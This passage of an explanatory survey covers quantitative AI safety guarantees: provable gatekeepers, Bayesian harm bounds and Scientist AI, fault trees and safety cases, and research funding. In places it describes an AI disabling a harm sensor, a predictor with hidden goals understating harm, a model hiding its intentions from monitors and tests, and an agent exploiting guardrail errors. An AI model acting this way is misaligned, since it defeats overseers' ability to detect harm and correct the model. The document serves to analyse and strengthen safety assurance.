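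Omohundro has since said that, under the proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would provably make no others, and that it never meant an automatic judgement of which sequences are safe. This is a far more modest claim, because the board judges the biology and the proof only shows that the machine makes only what is on the list. Checking whether a sequence is on a list is simple, and the difficult part is preventing tampering with the machine. A short list would also block much legitimate research, which often needs new sequences, while a long one might let a customer order permitted pieces and join them into something dangerous.

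The defenders have also proposed a conservative biological test. It would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and permit the sequence only if no pair could help the virus enter a cell. This avoids simulating a whole body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. They acknowledge that the test is beyond current capabilities. It would also miss other routes to harm, such as a sequence that encodes a poison.

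A proof describes a design, so whichever version the manufacturer chose, buyers and inspectors would also need to know that the actual machine matches that design, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when someone tampers with it, so that it would then fail an authenticity check. In 2026, Ammann still lists linking a proof to the right system among the open problems.

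### Closed and open domains

A domain is closed if engineers can list what may happen in it and control what enters. For closed domains, the basic claims are no longer in serious doubt: a small program can check a proof from an untrusted source, certificates give valid bounds relative to a model, and verified software has withstood skilled attackers. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants safety research to include it. It is still unclear how many resources verification requires, particularly for large programs and for machines whose state takes dozens of numbers to describe.

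For open domains, such as conversation or the effects of new DNA on the body, nobody has shown a world model that is both sound and informative enough to be useful. Defenders of the approach expect AI to help people build better models. Critics reply that AI has made more progress with proofs than with modelling. Tegmark and Omohundro, who defend the approach, also worry that turning all of an AI's knowledge into code may require human-level AI, by which time it could be too late. The steep rise in AI's mathematical ability since 2023 strengthens the defenders' case on proofs, but it doesn't provide a model of how a new protein behaves in the body.

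A gatekeeper also protects people only from the systems whose actions it checks. Hatfield-Dodds expects developers to prefer ordinary machine learning wherever it outperforms verified software. Even an AI that only answers questions can become an agent if a user asks it for the best next action and sends each answer to a robot. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with hardware that runs only approved code, but that requires worldwide standards. By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely than when the British programme began. The programme had by then turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

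## Bounding harm when the model of the world is uncertain

A gatekeeper's proof is only as reliable as its world model, and engineers rarely know that their model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) therefore propose keeping many models, which they call theories. Each theory has a weight that depends on how well it predicted past data. A guardrail then blocks an action if a theory that is still plausible predicts too much harm.

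The weights come from Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ), and after data D its weight is

> P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

with all the weights scaled to add up to 1. A theory gains weight if it gave the data a higher probability than its rivals did. It also gives a probability of harm, P(H | x, τ, D), where x describes the situation and the proposed action. One theory, τ*, is true, but nobody knows which.

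### The cost of caution

Suppose an AI system wants to drive a loaded warehouse cart across a loading bay, and there are three theories about the floor:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a crash | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| Damp | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Oily | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The last column adds up to 0.0436, the average chance of a crash. A more cautious rule is to find the theory with the largest product and use that theory's chance of a crash, which is 0.4.

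If the guardrail blocks any action with a risk above 5%, the cart goes when the guardrail uses the average and stops when it uses the cautious rule. Stopping is right if the floor is oily, because the true risk is then nine times the average. But according to the weights, there is a 90% chance that the floor is dry or damp and the cart takes an unnecessary detour.

If the weights are accurate, the average correctly predicts about 44 crashes in 1,000 decisions like this one. But it does not bound the risk on this warehouse's actual floor.

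More evidence reduces unnecessary caution. Suppose engineers send an empty test cart across, which is just as likely to crash but does no damage. After six crossings without a crash, the weight of the oily floor falls from 10% to about 0.5%. The damp floor then has the largest product, and the cautious estimate drops to 1%. The guardrail would have blocked these crossings for the loaded cart, so the evidence has to come from a safer source.

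### Independent observations

The cautious rule has a theorem behind it if the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. The theorem also assumes that the theories form a list (possibly an infinite one), that no two of them predict the same distribution of observations, and that τ* is on the list with a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, there is some number N such that after N or more observations

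> P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

where τ̃ is the theory with the largest product of weight and harm. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory ends up with the largest weight. The product for τ̃ is at least as large as the product for τ*, and its weight is no larger, so its probability of harm can't be smaller.

However, the theorem gives no value for N. If the floor is oily, the test cart still has a 4.7% chance of making six crossings without a crash, and the cautious rule would then estimate the risk at 1% when it is 40%. The theorem guarantees only that such mistakes eventually stop. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that extra assumptions about the theories would give a rate of convergence.

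### Observations that depend on earlier actions

An AI system's data usually depend on what it has already done. For example, a cart that avoids the loading bay learns little about the floor there. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a different result for this case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory, τ*, never falls below δ times its prior. The result still requires τ* to be on the list, but it allows several theories to make the same predictions.

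They explain this by treating 1 divided by the true theory's weight as a share price. The expected future price is never higher than the current one, so the chance of the price ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. The true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always keeping at least a twentieth of its starting weight.

The true probability of harm is therefore at most the largest product divided by δP(τ*). In the warehouse example, with δ at 5% and a prior of 0.1 for the true theory, this bound is 0.04/0.005 = 8, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

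A better bound uses a shortlist. The guardrail sorts the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. If α < δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

> P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, D) on the shortlist

In the warehouse, the three shares are 1, 1/3 and 0.1. With the same δ and prior, α has to be below 0.005, so the oily-floor theory stays on the shortlist and the bound is 0.4. Removing it would require an α above 0.1, and the confidence would then be below 80% even if the true theory had started with a prior of 0.5.

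### The exploding slot machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its "yes" features that are on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory with the same prior. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the round ends. The agent gets up to 25 pulls and favours the levers it expects to pay most, so seeking reward conflicts with safety.

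They ran 10,000 rounds with various guardrails and various limits on the permitted chance of an explosion:

| Guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true theory, for comparison | Almost no explosions under strict limits, many when the limit was 10% per pull |
| The average | No explosions under strict limits, many under looser ones |
| The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, like the shortlist with α near 0 |
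| The shortlist, α near 0 | Blocked almost everything, so few explosions and little reward |
| The shortlist, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| The shortlist, α near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so many explosions |

Even perfect knowledge did not help when the limit was 10%, because 25 pulls at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. In the experiment, the shortlist overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe levers. When α was large, the shortlist usually underestimated the risk from levers with a 50% chance of an explosion. The results therefore fit the theory but don't show that the cautious rules are better than the average. In the settings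 with few explosions, the agent could do little.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a similar but much larger system called "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. In June 2025, Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

The formal safety argument followed in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a "Predictor", a neural network that estimates how probable a statement is, given everything in its training data. Two rules are there to keep it honest:

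- **Its data separate facts from claims.** The data would not say "the floor is dry" on somebody's word. They would say that the night manager wrote this, and the Predictor would have to estimate whether it is true.
- **Training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.** Developers may not, for example, choose between two versions of the Predictor by looking at what happened after each was released.

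The argument concerns a Predictor that develops hidden goals and understates harm to achieve them. Its main theorem is

> P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards them. These are reasons to expect the product of R and C to be small, but they don't quantify it for a real network.

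This theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, whereas the 2024 theorems bound the true probability that an action causes harm. If the data never revealed a hazard, an honest Predictor would miss it and the theorem would still hold. The paper excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

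The new guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set factor, compared with not answering. Because the Predictor estimates the weighted average over theories, its figure for the loading bay would be 0.0436 rather than 0.4, unless the developer adds a safety margin.

The results so far are theoretical. The paper sets out requirements for turning text into facts and claims but does not give a finished procedure. LawZero's research page lists the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own activations, but no tests of a trained Scientist AI.

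The rest is still planned. In July 2026, LawZero announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components at scale. The immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that can be attached to existing commercial models. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that researchers were still building the system.

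### When the true theory is missing

The 2024 theorems fail if the true theory, τ*, is not on the list. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show this with a fair coin and an observer who has only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the first theory is about 4,800 times as probable as the second, and whenever tails are ten ahead, the reverse is true. A fair coin keeps producing leads of this size in both directions, so the observer keeps switching between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

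They reply that, in general, the weight still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" here means predicting the observations best, and a theory can do that while being badly wrong about a rare kind of harm.

Scientist AI would avoid the problem by allowing any theory that somebody could write in words, mathematics or code. This makes it much more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but it gives each theory a very small prior. If the prior halves with every extra bit of length, a theory that takes 100 bits to write has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. The shortlist would then need an α below about 4 × 10⁻³² for 95% confidence, and theories that improbable are likely to include one that predicts harm from almost any action.

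Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that stops optimising when pessimistic theories lower its expected reward too far, and proves that this rarely happens. However, no program can always determine when the expected reward has fallen that far.

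### Approximate weights

A computer can calculate 1,024 weights exactly, but not the weights of every theory someone could write down. The proposal is to train a neural network to estimate them. The guardrail also has to search for the cautious theory each time the agent proposes an action. Small errors in the weights can matter a lot. If the network gave the oily floor a weight of 0.005 instead of 0.1, the damp floor would have the largest product, and the cautious estimate would fall from 40% to 1%.

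In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio replies that such estimates can approach the exact weights as computing power grows, even without more data, so safety could improve as AI becomes more powerful. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a proof that, with enough computation, the Predictor almost never gives a confident answer that the exact weights don't support. But the proof assumes that the Predictor converges on the right values, and it doesn't establish how much computation is enough. Until someone can quantify the error, they recommend adding safety margins and declining to answer when the error may be large.

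### Defining and recording harm

The 2024 proposal needs data that carry information about harm, though not a written definition of it, and leaves the problem of producing those data to future work. When an instruction is ambiguous, each reading can be a separate theory. For example, "don't damage the goods" might or might not cover a dented box, and the cautious rule will tend to follow the stricter reading for as long as it remains plausible.

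Recording harm is also a problem. Suppose a sensor on the cart reports crashes. Under one theory, harm means a crash, and under another it means a report of a crash. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence can distinguish them. If the AI disconnects the sensor and then crashes the cart, the data will favour the second theory, under which no harm has occurred.

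The reply is that a small enough α will very probably keep both theories on the shortlist while the sensor works. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt, but this assurance does not extend to a second attempt.

For language models, even a precise definition of forbidden output may not be enough to separate it perfectly from permissible output. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers a model that can produce any finite text. If no algorithm can decide which of its outputs are forbidden, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The result does not estimate how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice.

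### Agents that search for mistakes

The shortlist bound covers every action at once, so if the weights were exact, an agent could not get around the bound by searching through actions. But Goodhart's law applies to a neural network's estimates. If the most profitable plans are dangerous, an agent that picks the most profitable plan the guardrail allows will favour plans whose danger the network has missed.

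Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave this as an open problem, and the 2026 safety argument excludes adversarial queries. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI filtering prompts for a more powerful agent cannot reliably block all harmful prompts. It also argues that if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent, there may be no reason to use the untrusted agent.

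The Predictor only estimates probabilities, so a system that acts also needs something to propose actions. The 2026 design therefore allows a program to combine an untrusted agent with the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) would add independent verification and operational controls around both, so that an action the Predictor misjudges still has to pass other checks.

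## Combining the evidence into one risk figure

A developer may have a proof about one component, test results for another and only an expert's guess about how often criminals will attack. To decide whether to release the system, someone has to combine this evidence into one estimate of the risk of harm. Engineers in other industries do this with diagrams that break an accident down into smaller events, whose probabilities are easier to estimate.

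### Fault trees and event trees

Suppose an AI agent pays a company's invoices, and criminals send the company 2,000 fake ones a year. Each has to get past three checks: the agent examines the invoice, a second AI model reviews the payment, and a clerk decides whether to approve it. Each check misses 1% of fake invoices.

An event tree starts with something going wrong and works forward. Here it starts when a fake invoice arrives, and it branches at each check depending on whether the check catches the invoice. Later branches can cover what happens after payment, such as whether the bank recovers the money. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

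A fault tree starts with the accident and works backward to its causes. Here the accident is the company losing money, which happens if a fake invoice gets past all three checks or if a thief with a stolen password makes a payment directly. The tree joins the three missed checks with an AND gate, because all three have to fail, and the two routes with an OR gate, because either is enough to cause the loss.

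Adding the probabilities at an OR gate gives an upper bound on the combined probability, whether or not the causes are independent. But multiplying them at an AND gate is right only if the failures are independent. Without that assumption, three checks that each fail 1% of the time could all fail together as often as 1% of the time.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees. The paper notes that the approach works best when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. That is much harder for a language model that people use for almost anything.

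### A cause that all the safeguards share

If the three checks fail independently, a fake invoice gets past all of them with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With 2,000 fake invoices a year, the company would pay one about every 500 years.

But all three checks look up the supplier's bank details in the same list. Suppose the criminal first breaks into the list and changes the details in 0.5% of cases. All three checks then miss the fake invoice, so the probability of paying it is about 0.005, and the company pays ten fake invoices a year.

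Each check still misses 1% of fake invoices, half of them because of the altered list. Testing the checks one at a time would therefore give the same results as before. When nobody has altered the list, all three fail together about once in eight million cases, so almost all the risk comes from the altered list. A fourth check would hardly help if it used the same list, but a phone call to the supplier might.

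An event tree gives the right answer if the probability on each branch takes into account what has already happened. The first check misses 1% of fake invoices. The second misses about 50% of those, and the third misses 99.5% of what remains, so about 0.5% of fake invoices get past all three checks.

The company can look for shared causes of failure by testing all three checks together. If 0.5% of realistic fake invoices get past all three, 600 tests have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. But by the rule of three, supporting the figure of one in a million this way would take three million tests without a failure.

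Layers of protection around an AI model can also fail for the same reason. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes four layers, designed so that if one fails, others can help prevent harm. The company acknowledges that its monitoring works better when a model reveals its intentions in its written reasoning. A model that had learned to hide its intentions might get past the monitor and also do well in tests of whether it does what its developers want. Multiplying the failure rates of the two safeguards would then give far too low a figure for the chance that both fail.

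### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common format with three parts. For the invoices, they could be:

- **Claim:** at most one fake invoice in a million leads to a payment.
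- **Evidence:** in tests, each check missed 1% of fake invoices.
- **Argument:** the checks fail independently, so the three rates can be multiplied.

In this example the evidence is sound and the argument is wrong. An engineer who suspects as much can include the doubt in the figure. Let q be the probability that the argument is wrong, ε the failure probability if it is right, and r the failure probability if it is wrong. Then

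> P(failure) = (1 − q) × ε + q × r

Suppose the engineer is 90% sure that the checks share no cause of failure, and thinks that 0.5% of fake invoices would get through if they do share one. The risk figure is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.005, or about 0.0005. That is about 500 times the original claim, even though the engineer thinks the claim is probably right. The engineer would have to be 99.98% sure for the doubt to add no more than one in a million.

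Running more tests of each check reduces δ, the allowance for bad luck in sampling, but leaves q where it was.

Long arguments leave more room for doubt. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), confidence in the main claim depends on confidence in every sub-claim, argument and piece of evidence beneath it. If a case needs 20 sub-claims to be true and each is 99% certain, the main claim may be only about 80% certain. A second argument for the same claim can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the first one's flaws. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% only if their flaws are unrelated.

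A safety case can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products rely on another company's model, which that company may update outside the product owner's control. After an update, the evidence in the safety case describes the previous version of the system.

### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on harm from AI comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly damage as

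> number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups make ten attempts each per year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the expected damage rises to about $101 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if all four estimates are double the true values, the result is 16 times the true figure.

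The researchers worked in six steps:

1. They chose representative combinations of attacker, target and method.
2. They divided each attack into the steps it needs, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.
3. They estimated each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. They chose tests of AI ability that might indicate how much AI helps. These were Cybench and BountyBench, two collections of hacking tasks.
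5. They asked experts how much each factor would rise if an AI system could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. They drew a value for each factor at random from one expert's range, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times to get a distribution of damage.

Only some of the inputs are measurements:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What AI can do now | Test results: Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55% of Cybench tasks, and an OpenAI system completed 12.5% of BountyBench tasks |
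| Attacks without AI | Threat reports and past cases, with gaps filled by judgement; one expert reviewed each model |
| How much AI helps, for ransomware attacks on smaller firms | Judgement of nine cybersecurity experts |
| How much AI helps, for the other eight kinds of attack | Estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts; one human reviewed them |

The link between test scores and harm, which matters most for a claim about AI, therefore rests entirely on judgement. Even the human estimates were sometimes odd. One expert estimated that a factor would be a third as large with AI as without it, and another gave the same answer however difficult the tasks were.

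The researchers ran the ransomware model (in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment) with both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Once the factors were multiplied, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. A few extreme outcomes also pulled the average of the human results above at least three-quarters of the individual results.

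The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduced it in the other two, which cover espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The reductions may be partly an artefact of how the values were estimated. The original estimates allowed for a few very large values, which raised their average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which have a lower average even if attackers are no less capable.

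Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their models leave out improvements in defence, which raises the estimated damage, and entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers it. They also assume that criminals can get around an AI model's safeguards, so the results do not measure how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

Shared causes are a problem here as well. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be connected, and that most current models assume no connections, usually without justification. SaferAI's method accounts for some of these connections. Experts estimate the probability of each step given success in the one before, and each run takes all its values from the same expert, so that one person's general pessimism affects every factor together.

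Bayesian networks, diagrams of which events affect the probability of others, can represent more of these connections. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, functions that describe how variables move together. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of causes, each with its own probability, and experts would have to guess most of those probabilities.

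### Ratings in words

A developer can avoid these difficulties by describing the overall risk in words. But when a system card, the document published with a new model, calls a risk "low" or "very low", one reader may think of one in 100 and another of one in a million. It is also unclear whether the rating applies to one conversation, one year or the model's whole period of use. Nothing short of a catastrophe could clearly show that the rating was wrong, and even a catastrophe could happen through bad luck when the risk was low.

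The limits that developers set themselves can be just as vague. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift", a phrase used for help with biological weapons. Governments have not set precise limits either. They also report that California's law SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but covers risks that could "plausibly" contribute to one. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

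Developers publish numbers about parts of the problem, such as how far training reduced covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats this result as an implicit argument that the company has reduced a risk. The reduction would be one branch of an event tree. To calculate a figure for harm, the developer would also need to estimate how often the model acts covertly in real use, how often somebody notices in time, and how much damage the remaining cases do.

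### How safety cases fail review

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case whose main claim was that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one.

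Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the case. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise it as unusually explicit, but found problems at every level:

- **The claim was incomplete.** The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. It also did not specify whether the system included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
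- **The argument had counterexamples.** In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty orders. Neither involved any stealth.
- **The evidence was about something narrower.** The test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on these particular tasks. They gave only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.
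- **The remaining risk had no figure.** DeepMind listed several possible flaws in its own argument but did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why it was acceptable.

Knight Capital's loss is too small to count as severe under the reviewers' own definition, but the CrowdStrike loss is large enough, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. That one case shows that severe harm does not require stealth. The reviewers judged the document by the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research. They also had little contact with DeepMind, which might have been able to answer some of their questions.

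Feakins and colleagues see a more general problem in how AI researchers have adapted safety cases. They cite a published template that uses test evidence to support the claim that a system "poses no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Most work on AI safety cases also concentrates on the moment of release. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. A safety case written only at the end of development can become "paper safety", a document that approves a decision already made.

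In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says that structured safety documentation should be required at an earlier stage, before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

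According to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's guidelines also require someone from another team to look for holes in the safety case, assess the risk independently and write a dissent. Any senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

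These rules address the reviewers' complaint about one-sided arguments, but the dissenter still works for OpenAI, and outsiders may find other flaws. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company resumed this kind of training on 1 October with additional safeguards. Later that month, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system.

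### Discipline or false precision

Numbers make mistakes in risk estimates easier to find. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a prediction of a "significant" increase in damage is very hard to refute. If a model predicts a tenfold increase and the yearly damage stays the same, people know they have to revise the model. Giving each step its own number also shows where two experts disagree, so the experts can argue about the number of attackers, for example, instead of whether AI is dangerous.

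The argument against a single risk figure is that it can hide how little anyone knows. Barrett and colleagues considered calculating how strongly each test result supported DeepMind's claims, but did not report point estimates in their main findings. The inputs would have been highly subjective, the evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was over whether the tests measured the right thing, which a more precise calculation would not have settled. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI worked on both this review and the cybercrime models, so a researcher can reasonably favour numbers for one problem and words for another.

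Jackson and colleagues describe a compromise by Wisakanto and others, who place each risk in a broad band and record the assumptions behind it. This suits current evidence better than a single figure. When two groups of experts differ by a factor of ten, a band at least that wide is about as precise as the evidence allows, and it is still far more informative than "low".

Rough numbers can also guide decisions before anyone trusts the total. In the invoice example, the engineer's 10% doubt about a shared cause is only a guess, but it makes the risk about 500 times the original claim. A 1% doubt would still make it about 50 times the claim. In either case, the company should protect the supplier list before it improves any of the three checks.

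### Questions to ask about a claimed guarantee

1. Which system does the figure describe, including its tools and safeguards, and has anyone changed it since?
2. What counts as a failure, and would two careful people agree on whether one had occurred?
3. Is the figure per use, per year or per attack, and what does it come to at the expected scale of use?
4. Does it cover people who deliberately search for failures, and a model that might recognise a test?
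5. Which inputs did somebody prove, which did somebody measure, and which did somebody guess?
6. Which probabilities did the author multiply together, and what could make those failures happen at once?
7. How likely is the argument to be wrong, and how large would the risk be then?
8. Who tried to refute the claim, and did they have the access and the independence to succeed?
9. What observation would show that the figure is too low, and who would act on it?

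## Who funds this research and why they fund so little of it

David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wrote in 2024 that very little research effort was going into quantitative safety guarantees, even compared with AI safety as a whole. He made the claim in the original thesis of Safeguarded AI, the programme he directed at the British research agency ARIA. As programme director, he had a reason to call the field neglected, so the claim needs checking. Whether it holds depends on which research one counts.

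Two neighbouring fields have plenty of people working in them. Researchers who verify neural networks have held a competition every year since 2020, and 13 tools took part in 2026. Both companies and universities build AI systems that prove mathematical theorems, and Ammann's May 2026 call for proposals describes interest and investment in these abilities as growing.

Both fields produce parts that a guarantee for a frontier model might need. But a verifier for image classifiers cannot bound how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice, and someone must state a theorem before a theorem prover can try to prove it. Dalrymple's claim is about research that tries to guarantee how frontier models, or systems built with them, behave in use.

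### Headcounts

Arb Research publishes a yearly survey of technical AI safety called the *Shallow Review*. Its 2025 edition has an entry, *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, for research on AI systems whose outputs provably comply with a specification and a world model. The entry puts the number of people working on this at the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time researchers. The review also has estimates for related approaches and for some larger fields:

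| Line of work | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Proofs that a safety procedure would work with unlimited resources | 5–10 |
| Heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center's approach | 1–10 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Working out the mechanisms inside neural networks | 100–200 |
| Adjusting models' behaviour through training | More than 500 |

The first four rows add up to between 17 and 130 people. The sum may count some people twice because the review lists LawZero under guaranteed safe AI and has a separate row for its main project, Scientist AI.

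These figures are very rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. They looked for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for papers by about 120 safety researchers. They could easily have missed a mathematician who works on certificates for random processes and never uses those words. They also left out security research, where ARIA's programme has since moved.

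The true number is probably well above ten. Ammann's programme alone lists 22 theory projects, most of them at British universities. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham leads one on certificates in the same family as the danger score V for the warehouse cart. Stefano Gogioso leads another on calculations for verifying neural networks. Many of the others develop mathematics for describing and combining models of complex systems, which is far from being applicable to any frontier model.

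Even 130 people would be about a quarter of the number who adjust models' behaviour through training. So Dalrymple's claim holds for guarantees about frontier AI, though it would be wrong for formal verification in general.

### What ARIA set out to show

Safeguarded AI is the largest project in this area with a published budget and a detailed public history. It is a programme of ARIA, which Parliament created and a government department sponsors. According to ARIA's *Funding*, the agency's programmes cost between £10 million and £100 million each. Safeguarded AI has £59 million.

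The first version of the thesis appeared in February 2024. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate, by the end of the programme, an AI system that managed something like a power grid or a clinical trial better and more robustly than existing methods, with a quantitative guarantee. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds.

The programme's main purpose was to change minds. Dalrymple hoped the demonstration would persuade scientists that AI with guarantees was practical, and that states and companies would then agree to use the most powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper. He modelled their choice as a game in which cooperation becomes a rational option if the safer route takes less than about 15 years and, along the way, earns more than about 5% of what unrestricted AI could earn. He assumed that decision-makers currently expect the safer route to take 30 years and earn 3%, and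 that after a successful programme they would expect 13 years and 6%. These figures are assumptions for the model, not evidence of what decision-makers believe.

Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each of which challenged a common reason for not pursuing guarantees:

| Area | Doubt to overcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what makes a system safe in the real world | ARIA increased the funding and widened the scope |
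| Machine learning | Training an AI system that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | ARIA cancelled this area in 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody would use such a system, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI | ARIA let the first projects finish, dropped the planned second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

### The £18 million award that ARIA cancelled

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning area £18 million, or 31% of the budget, in a single award. It first offered to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals. It then opened the main competition to everyone with a call for proposals on 25 June 2025.

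The winner had to be a non-profit organisation based in the UK, with world-class cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about its technology served humanity. Companies and universities could run the project only by setting up an affiliated non-profit. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. The deadline was 1 October 2025, and the work was to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

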